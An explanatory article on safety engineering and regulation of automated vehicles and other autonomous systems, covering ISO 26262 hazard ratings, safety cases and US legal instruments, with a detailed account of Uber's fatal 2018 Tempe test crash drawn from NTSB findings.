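# Internal safety procedures and mandatory testing standards for high-impact autonomous systems

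## How companies judge the safety of autonomous systems, and how the law can check them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, automated flight controls and AI agents that operate computers on a user's behalf. A failure can hurt people who never agreed to use the product, so someone has to judge before release whether it is safe enough. The company that built it makes that judgment first. Some governments publish advice, some order repairs after a defect is found, and some keep a product off the market until an official has approved its design. Companies, regulators and safety advocates disagree about how much compulsory tests would improve on what companies already do.

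Much of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise at all times. From Level 3 up, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within set conditions. A Level 3 system may still prompt the driver to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within those conditions. A Level 5 system, which nobody sells yet, would drive anywhere.

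### The steps of an internal release decision

A company begins by defining the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system should work. A robotaxi firm might limit its vehicles to the streets of one city, at speeds below 70 km/h and when there is no snow. Each exclusion removes hazards, but only if the vehicle can recognise that it has left the domain and respond safely.

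The next step is a hazard analysis, a structured list of what could go wrong, how badly and how often, and what will prevent it. Engineers at the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, did this analysis for a generic lane-centering system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*). They first drew the boundary of the system and wrote down their assumptions. They then listed the hazards, rated them, and turned each into a safety goal. Finally, they traced each goal back to the components that could violate it and derived requirements for those components.

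Identifying hazards is a fairly mechanical process. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) lists 24 functions of the system and applies seven guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". This gave 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could endanger the vehicle, and the analysts reduced these to five hazards. They include steering too little, so that the car drifts out of its lane, and steering too much, which drives it out. Using a separate method that looks for commands that become unsafe in a particular context, the analysts also found a situation where neither the driver nor the system is steering.

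The rating then determines how much effort engineers put into each hazard and what safeguards they add. They often choose between fail-safe and fail-operational designs. A fail-safe system detects a fault and enters a safe state. For example, it may switch off with a warning when two controllers disagree. That works if an alert driver can take the wheel. Without one, the system usually has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps its essential functions after a first fault, which requires more duplicate parts.

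In a notice seeking comments on a possible framework for automated driving, the US federal agency for vehicle safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020), described development as a loop. Developers keep using simulation and test tracks while prototypes drive on public roads, and they add unusual situations from the road to their simulations. Early road tests rely on safety drivers, who sit in the car to intervene, and on rapid software changes, so a car being tested on public roads may be far from ready for release. Later tests build statistical confidence in mature software under the conditions in which it is meant to operate.

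Testing cannot bring the risk to zero, so someone must decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is what remains after the safeguards. The aim of ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, is freedom from "unreasonable risk". Becker and colleagues note that the standard counts a risk as unreasonable if society's moral ideas would rule it out in the situation concerned. This definition sets no numerical limit. Engineers therefore use rules of thumb, for instance that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or that a new system should be at least as safe overall as whatever it replaces. Both still leave a judgement to a manager, who may also be responsible for meeting the launch date.

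After release the company monitors crashes, near misses and complaints, and changes the software. Every substantial change in principle reopens the earlier steps.

### Rating one hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazard three scores. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), reflects whether the driver or others nearby could avert the harm by reacting in time. A lookup table converts the scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Hazards rated QM, which is below A, require only ordinary quality management.

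When all three scores are 1 or above, their sum determines the class. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A potentially fatal hazard can therefore get a low class if it seldom arises or if drivers can easily cope with it.

In the drifting-car example, Becker and colleagues suppose that the car is travelling at between 100 and 130 km/h on a divided highway when the lane-centering system steers too little, and that the car leaves the road and hits something rigid. They rate severity S3 because such a crash can kill, exposure E4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in conditions like these, and controllability C3 because they assume a Level 2 system whose driver has stopped paying attention. The ratings add up to 10, which puts the hazard in class D.

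Assuming an engaged driver lowers the same hazard's rating by two classes, from D to B. If severity and exposure stay at S3 and E4, a B requires a controllability of C1, "simply controllable". Three of the other four hazards also rate B with an engaged driver and D otherwise. The fourth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, rates D either way.

Good evidence supports the assumption that supervisors will be inattentive. People who supervise a system that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, which is called automation complacency. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which drivers, after less than an hour of automated driving, took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 29 to 54 metres in that extra time. In other studies they review, drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention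 to the road.

Becker and colleagues reserve the engaged rating for systems whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged. A less careful company could assume that its customers will be attentive, rate the hazard B in good faith, and sell the product to people who will use it under conditions that warrant a D. The rating calculation would not reveal the error.

The Volpe engineers, who worked from the 2011 edition, found no clear guidance on controllability for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which may lack a steering wheel, and they assigned C3 to every hazard at those levels. This is prudent, but it means that controllability, one of the three scores, no longer distinguishes between hazards.

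### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a dead sensor, a corrupted signal or a programming error. But a working camera can still lose the lane markings in the glare of a low sun. Some lane-centering systems follow the car ahead where markings are missing, and if that car weaves, the automated car may weave too, even though every component is working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. It deals with the limits of sensors and algorithms, gaps in the specification, and misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver misunderstanding what the system can do. Practitioners generally exclude deliberate abuse, such as fixing a weight to the steering wheel to fool a sensor that checks for hands.

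The method sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. Developers address a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to address. Engineers search for them through structured brainstorming, simulation and road testing, and each one they find becomes a known scenario, but nobody can demonstrate that none are left. Most failures of AI agents belong here too, since the software typically runs as built but does something its developers did not want.

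### Safety cases and safety management systems

A list of passed tests proves rather little about hazards of this sort, so developers have turned to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the standards body UL issued in April 2020 primarily for automated driving, is based on safety cases. According to NHTSA's summary, a safety case under UL 4600 contains goals, argumentation and evidence. In an invented example, the goal is that a robotaxi does not endanger anyone when heavy rain takes it outside its operational design domain. The argument is that the vehicle detects the rain early enough, can always reach a safe stopping place, and creates no greater danger by stopping there. Sensor trials, simulation results and road-test logs provide the evidence for each claim. A reader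 who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to challenge.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that car makers widely treat the safety argument as something to finish after the engineering is complete. Engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have, a bias the paper links to severe incidents in aviation and other fields. The alternative is to draft the argument in the concept phase, let it shape the design, and keep revising it after release. Loba and colleagues cite a similar interpretation of the UL 4600 standard, in which product development is based on the safety case. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, has published its own safety case approach.

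The weakness of a safety case is that the company chooses the goals, the measures and how much evidence is enough. Its value therefore depends largely on how carefully it is reviewed by people who did not write it.

Unlike a safety case, which concerns a product, a safety management system concerns the organisation behind it. The concept matured in civil aviation. It has four parts. Safety policy sets out management's commitments and who is accountable for what. Safety risk management is the cycle of finding, rating and reducing hazards described above. Safety assurance means using audits, data and investigations to check that the safeguards work in practice and that staff follow the procedures. Safety promotion consists of training and communication, including ways for employees to report problems without fear of punishment. A company can have capable engineers and still lack such a system,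 as Uber's self-driving unit did when its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A policy of this kind is vague if it lacks any of five things: a measure, a threshold, a responsible person, a check, or a consequence. A promise to release a vehicle only when it is ready has none of them. A hypothetical rule with all five would forbid the head of safety to approve driverless operation if the last 100,000 supervised miles included more than two incidents that would have ended in a collision had the safety driver not stepped in. A team outside engineering would count the incidents, and the company would take the cars off the road if the rate after release exceeded the limit. An outsider might think these invented figures far too lax, but the rule is specific enough for the outsider to say so and to find out later whether the company kept to it.

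A precise rule can still be a bad one. NHTSA warned that a premature government standard might measure the wrong aspect of performance, miss what matters and create an unreliable sense of security. The same surely applies to a company's internal rules.

### From the laboratory to the public

A system that has passed its maker's tests meets different conditions in public use, most obviously unforeseen situations. Public roads are what Loba and colleagues call an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable, or still changing. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions studies in which partially automated cars or their sensors struggled with snow, work zones, and worn or temporary road markings, all of which are ordinary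 driving conditions.

The users also change, from trained operators who are paid to watch the road to customers who have an owner's manual instead of training. The studies in the same briefing describe customers who lose vigilance, fail to supervise, or rely too much on the technology. In surveys, between a quarter and a third of owners of partially automated cars rarely use the optional automation, some because they do not know how.

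Scale and frequent updates also make safety hard to judge from testing. If a dangerous error occurs on average once in a million miles, a test programme of 100,000 miles has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, while a public fleet that drives a million miles a day will have about one a day. More test miles may not solve this, because the software keeps changing. As the Congressional Research Service points out, an updated system may perform differently from earlier versions, which makes a record of miles without a crash less reliable as evidence. A company that updates every few weeks is in a sense releasing each new version on the basis of the previous version's record.

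### What the law can require

Legal instruments differ in how much a company must show before it exposes the public to its system. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are guidance, incident reporting, self-certification backed by recalls, permits, and type approval.

Agencies can write and revise guidance quickly, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. NHTSA has issued guidance on automated driving since 2016 and has invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Non-binding measures sometimes work. NHTSA encouraged carmakers to fit more vehicles with electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids and rollovers, by adding rollover tests to its consumer ratings in 2001 and 2003. By NHTSA's account, 29 percent of model-year 2006 vehicles had it before any rule required it. Buyers could compare those ratings at the dealership, but it is harder to compare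 how well robotaxis make driving decisions.

Incident reporting rules require companies to disclose incidents only after they happen. A 2021 NHTSA order, since amended several times, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The regulator learns from these reports about patterns that a company might prefer to handle privately. The order does not set a minimum level of safety for vehicles.

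Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. This is the basic American arrangement for cars. NHTSA sets minimum standards, makers certify their own vehicles, and the agency tests samples and investigates complaints. If a vehicle breaches a standard or has a safety defect, the maker must recall it by notifying owners and providing a remedy at its own expense, often an over-the-air software update. Recalls are powerful because they cover every affected vehicle in the country, but they deal with vehicles already in use.

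The federal standards cover brakes, lamps, airbags and the like, but none sets a minimum for how well an ADS drives. A robotaxi's maker must certify its windscreen wipers but not its ability to detect pedestrians. NHTSA explained why in 2020. By law a standard must be practicable and objective, so that repeated tests give identical results, and the agency had neither crash data on mature systems nor any such vehicle to buy and test. It suggested that a precautionary standard might be unlawful. It also doubted that an obstacle course alone could adequately measure driving competence, and noted that one-time tests of a finished vehicle are poor at verifying how it handles rare situations and whether it stays reliable over its life. The agency therefore asked whether it could use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, which govern the development process, in guidance or regulation. According to the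 Congressional Research Service, NHTSA was still analysing the comments in March 2026.

These objections are strong against a single pass-or-fail driving test, but weaker against review by an official who reads the company's safety case before the system is released and can refuse approval.

A permit allows a named company to operate under conditions, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it. In the United States, permits for automated driving come mainly from the states, 43 of which had passed some legislation on automated vehicles by February 2026. Their rules vary on whether a backup driver must be present and whether companies may carry paying passengers. In July 2020, 66 companies held Californian permits to test with a safety driver, and only two of them could test without one. How much a permit protects the public depends on what the applicant must prove. The authority may require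 a demonstrated level of performance, or little more than insurance and a completed form. Where a federal standard governs some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not impose a different one.

A maker may ask NHTSA for an exemption to sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet federal safety standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel. When the agency granted one to Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles with no occupants, it required the company to file reports and could end the exemption if it failed to do so.

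Type approval is the strongest of these instruments. An authority must approve the design before anyone may sell or use it, so the manufacturer bears the burden of proof from the start. Loba and colleagues note that international regulation makes a safety argument part of the application for automated vehicles. Much depends on whether the authority has the staff and knowledge to judge the application. If it lacks them, it may turn to delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's own employees do part of the approval work on its behalf.

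The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, falls outside this ranking. It is a federal agency separate from NHTSA and the Department of Transportation, and it chooses which road crashes to investigate. Its investigators can examine the vehicle and its data, obtain company records and interview staff. The board then publishes a probable cause and addresses recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar crash, whether a manufacturer, a state or NHTSA. It cannot order a recall, impose a fine, set a standard or revoke a permit, and recipients may decline its recommendations. Because the board writes no vehicle rules, it has little reason to spare the agency that does, and it often criticises the regulator as well as the company in its reports. Investigators also reconstruct in detail what managers knew and decided before a crash, which companies seldom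 disclose voluntarily.

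## Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by an automated driving system that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee responsible for supervising the system, was behind the wheel but had been looking down. The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), for which investigators obtained the car's sensor data, video from the cabin and Uber's internal records.

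Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a division with more than 1,000 employees and 40 test cars in Tempe, developed the system. The prototype was meant eventually to need no driver on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. At the time of the crash, it had been controlling the car for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

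### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software built a picture of the road from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then used the object's class and tracking history, the record of where the object had already been, to predict where it would go. For instance, it would normally predict that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

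According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, however, whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new. The software also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it had consistently classed that person as a pedestrian, and it never classed Herzberg as one.

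| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
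| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

In every entry before the last, the software predicted that she would either stand still or travel along the road beside the car, but she was walking across the road. When she reached the edge of the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency.

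Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began. Uber said it had introduced the delay because a prototype produces false alarms, which would otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

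If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked when braking within the limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The alert therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

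### What braking could have achieved

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a stops within a distance of v²/2a. The Uber was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, 1.2 seconds before impact. Its later recorded speeds (40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds before impact and 39.0 mph at 0.02 seconds) imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact at that moment.

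At the system's braking limit of 0.71 g, the car would have needed 19.3² / (2 × 7.0), or about 26.6 metres, to stop. That is over 4 metres more than it had, so it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 or 18 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road surface. At that rate, it would have needed 19.3² / (2 × 9.0), or about 20.7 metres, and would have stopped about 1.6 metres before reaching her.

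This arithmetic leaves out brake delay, the time brakes take to reach full force. At 19.3 metres per second, the car covered 1.9 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a very short delay would have removed the margin. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 0.92 g would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph. Emergency braking at that point therefore probably could not have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg, but it could have made the impact far less violent. It might also have prevented the collision without stopping the car, because she was walking out of its path. Braking at 0.71 g would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, enough for her to walk about another half metre.

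Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, 5 metres per second cubed, was an even tighter constraint. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, longer than the time left before impact. Even if the software had started braking at once within this limit, the car would still have been doing more than 30 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

The car travelled almost 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the one-second suppression. But the system had already failed more seriously by not keeping Herzberg's tracking history. The car was about 107 metres away when radar first detected her, and braking gently from then on, at less than 0.2 g, would have stopped it in time. If the system had kept that history, it might have avoided the emergency.

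### The safeguards Uber removed

The XC90 has a factory-installed system that warns of a forward collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not react. It can detect pedestrians and cyclists. On Uber's test cars, it switched off whenever the ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them.

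Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways, and the car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulated warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before impact.

Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the stated upper limit of the pedestrian function, until about a second before the crash. But independent evidence supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before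 hitting it. NTSB investigators concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced. No federal standard required automatic braking, so Uber broke no vehicle rule by switching it off.

Uber also removed the second operator. Until the autumn of 2017, one person sat in the driver's seat of each test car and watched the road, while another sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made events easier to record, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. The company told investigators that this was an operational decision that allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

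Recording an event on the tablet took only one or two touches, but the driver now had to look away from the road to do it. The change also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg or objected to a colleague watching television. Vasquez had begun her training as an event recorder and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

Each of these decisions had a plausible reason. Together, they made one person's attention the main protection against the software's misjudgments. Nobody at Uber had the dedicated job of assessing their combined effect.

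### Vague rules and unenforced rules

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no safety management experience, also handled the safety manager's duties. The group had a technical team working on system safety, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, but that team did not run the operational side of road testing.

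Uber had no plan and relied instead on core values that it called "norms". The factual report reproduces eight of them, including "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", and none of the eight mentions safety. The norms contain no measure or threshold and don't specify who could stop a test, so an inspector could not have determined whether Uber was following them. Uber's approach to fatigue was nearly as loose. It limited driving to 10 hours and required breaks, but its only guidance on tiredness was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

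Other rules were clear. Operators could not use a hand-held phone while driving a test car. Uber put any physical use of a phone in the most serious of its three disciplinary categories, for which the penalty was dismissal. Posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. Uber could check whether operators complied because it had installed a camera facing the operator in every test car.

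Uber's supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings of operators, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissal. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. Since checks were infrequent, the real number of offenders was probably higher than 18. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

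Uber neglected its drug-testing policy as well as its phone policy. It modelled the drug-testing policy on the federal rules for commercial drivers, with tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident. But it gave pre-employment tests only to employees who started in or before May 2017. Vasquez started in June and never took a test, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene but did not ask for one. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue affected her driving, so the lack of testing did not cause the crash.

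These two kinds of weakness need different remedies. Someone had to write the missing safety plan and decide who could halt testing. The phone ban was adequate as written, but a supervisor needed to check compliance by regularly watching a sample of the video and recording each review.

### Automation complacency

Tempe's police chief initially suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid. Wiener Zeitung's *Der Wilde Westen der Roboter-Autos* reported her as saying that Herzberg had stepped straight out of the shadows. Four days after the crash, police re-enacted the scene at the same time of night. An officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer was driving slowly and presumably knew what to look for, but NTSB investigators also found the road much better lit than it looks in the car's video.

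The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and 74 metres away. The driver would have had about 1.9 seconds to apply the brakes fully and still stop in time. The 1.9-second estimate looks conservative, because by the formula used above, the car needed about 22 metres to stop from the speed it was travelling, which would have left the driver roughly 2.6 seconds to react.

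Vasquez did not have that time because she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up only about 1 second before it. Cabin video shows she looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road during the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

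The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It drew on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, and on studies that found the effect in simulated industrial monitoring, in air traffic control and in aviation crashes. The NTSB had also found it in the 1995 grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so a developer who improves a prototype may also make its supervisor less alert. Complacency also tends to be greater in complex tasks, which counts against Uber's decision to give one person two jobs.

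Streaming records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television programme from 9:16 p.m., before the car reached the public road, until 9:59 p.m. The investigators described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed her behaviour to complacency in a concurring statement, though complacency explains wandering attention more easily than it explains playing a programme. She had completed the same loop in autonomous mode 73 times, and he thought so many uneventful trips had taught her that watching the road was unnecessary.

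Her lawyers later disputed what she had been looking at. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, they said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. She had instead told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data show no such interaction. The cabin camera could not see the phone. If the lawyers were right, Uber's communications were part of the distraction, and the case for personal misconduct is weaker.

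Uber needed a countermeasure under any of these accounts. It had already caught 18 other operators using their phones, which was evidence that training and the threat of dismissal were not enough to prevent it. Uber's emergency design also depended on the driver being engaged, the same assumption that lowers a hazard's rating under ISO 26262, and its disciplinary files contradicted that assumption.

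### Probable cause and the courts

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired (tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood) and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

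The NTSB named the operator first, which gave most prominence to the failure closest in time to the crash. It does not assign legal fault, however, and it addressed all six recommendations to organisations. Landsberg wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, cautioned that this did not exonerate the company, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms within about two weeks of the crash, according to Gazeta's *Uber fecha acordo com família de mulher morta por seu carro autônomo*.

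Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. A conviction could have brought eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

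### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state, and in May 2018 Uber closed its Tempe operation. Uber conducted an internal review and commissioned an external one. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber's engineers had changed most of the features that had failed in Tempe. The software now kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing between junctions. Uber removed the one-second suppression, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent. It reported no rise in false alarms at the new, lower speed. Within nine months of the crash, Uber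 had also solved the problems that had justified switching off Volvo's collision system, which now stayed on during automated driving. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority over the brakes.

In a simulation of the crash, Uber's September 2018 software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time to avoid her. This result is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds, because the engineers who revised the software already knew the scenario in detail.

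Each car again carried two operators. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, began regular drug tests, and had operators sign the phone policy as a separate document. Any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. A new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, took over training and operational safety under managers with long experience in the field.

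Uber also began to build a safety management system, which it expected would take four or five years. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, and recommended that Uber complete the system. In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information, as Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. That December, well before the system was due to be complete, it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of automated driving.

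### What a review of the test plan could have caught

No official had to approve any of Uber's arrangements before the crash. Uber had come to Arizona in 2016 after a dispute over test permits in California. A 2015 order by Arizona's governor let companies test automated vehicles without applying to anyone, provided that a person inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing with nobody in the car to submit a written statement, which the state had no process for checking. Uber did not have to submit one because it always had an operator on board.

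The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to explain, in an application, how they would manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts assess the application before the state issued a permit. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

Light regulation has not obviously made Arizona's robotaxis more dangerous than those elsewhere. Archer (2026) ranks the Phoenix area best on crash rate in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*. But a good record for cars in commercial service is weak evidence on whether someone should have examined the test plan for an immature prototype in 2018.

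A competent reviewer could have found several of the NTSB's concerns from paperwork. The kind of application the board proposed would have required Uber to explain how its software handled emergencies, so the reviewer would have learned that the car withheld braking for a second without alerting the operator, that it would not brake hard to reduce the force of a collision, and that Uber had switched off Volvo's system without matching its capabilities. The first request for documents would have made it obvious that Uber had no safety plan or safety manager. Asking who watched the cabin video, and how often, would have revealed that there were no routine checks.

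An applicant, however, might not have mentioned the loss of tracking history or recognised its importance. A physical test would have been more likely to reveal it. Uber already trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies and taught them to expect jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Sending a dummy with a bicycle across the automated car's path, as Thatcham did with the standard Volvo, would have tested the software against a hazard that Uber expected its staff to handle.

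Documents alone would not have revealed the poor enforcement. On paper, Uber had a phone ban backed by dismissal, a drug policy based on federal rules, a three-week training course and a camera in every car. An inspector would have needed the disciplinary records and a sample of the video, and would have had to return after testing began, to discover how little of this worked. Uber also dropped the second operator in the autumn of 2017, so officials who reviewed the plan only at the start of testing would have approved one with two people in the car. They would have learned of the decision only if Uber had been required to report significant changes.

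Pennsylvania's later guidance suggests that the outcome would have been uncertain even then. The state published it in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Applicants must describe how they will deal with inattentive operators, and all six companies that had applied by late 2019 had to supply more information before they received a permit. But the scheme is voluntary, and above 25 mph it allows a single operator who has had enhanced training. Uber could have cited its three-week training course and asked to keep one person in the car.

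## Voluntary safety reports in the United States, 2016 to 2026

While Uber was testing in Tempe, it did not have to tell the federal government how it kept its cars safe. NHTSA had published advice for developers and invited them to describe their safety measures in voluntary public reports. Uber published its first such report in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. NHTSA has since made crash reports compulsory and begun work on driving tests. But a company can still put an automated driving system into an otherwise conventional car and offer rides to the public before any federal official has reviewed how well it drives.

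### Twelve topics and no approval

NHTSA issued its first guidance on automated driving in September 2016. The agency asked developers for a letter covering 15 topics, and discussed whether Congress should empower it to approve vehicles before sale. A year later it replaced this guidance with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which dropped privacy, ethics, and registration and certification from the list, leaving 12 "safety elements". Five concern the driving itself: the company's system safety process, the operational design domain, detection of and response to objects and events, the fallback when something fails, and validation methods. The others are the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and training, and compliance with federal, state and local law.

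Each element is a topic to address and has no pass mark. For instance, a company should explain how it validates its system, but it chooses the tests, the number of miles and the acceptable rate of error. It can publish a summary of its approach as a voluntary safety self-assessment. NHTSA told companies that they did not need federal approval for these assessments and did not have to delay testing or release to write one.

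Guidance can still matter legally. NHTSA is preparing the first update to its guidance since 2017, covering safety management systems, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and interactions with emergency responders. *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, points out that the new text could indicate what the agency considers an unreasonable risk, and so influence its investigations. A company that ignored the guidance might find it harder to defend itself after a crash.

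### What the NTSB asked for

By the time the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in November 2019, NHTSA had received 16 self-assessments. California alone had issued test permits to 62 developers. At most about a quarter of those permit holders had filed one, since some of the companies that filed may not have tested in California.

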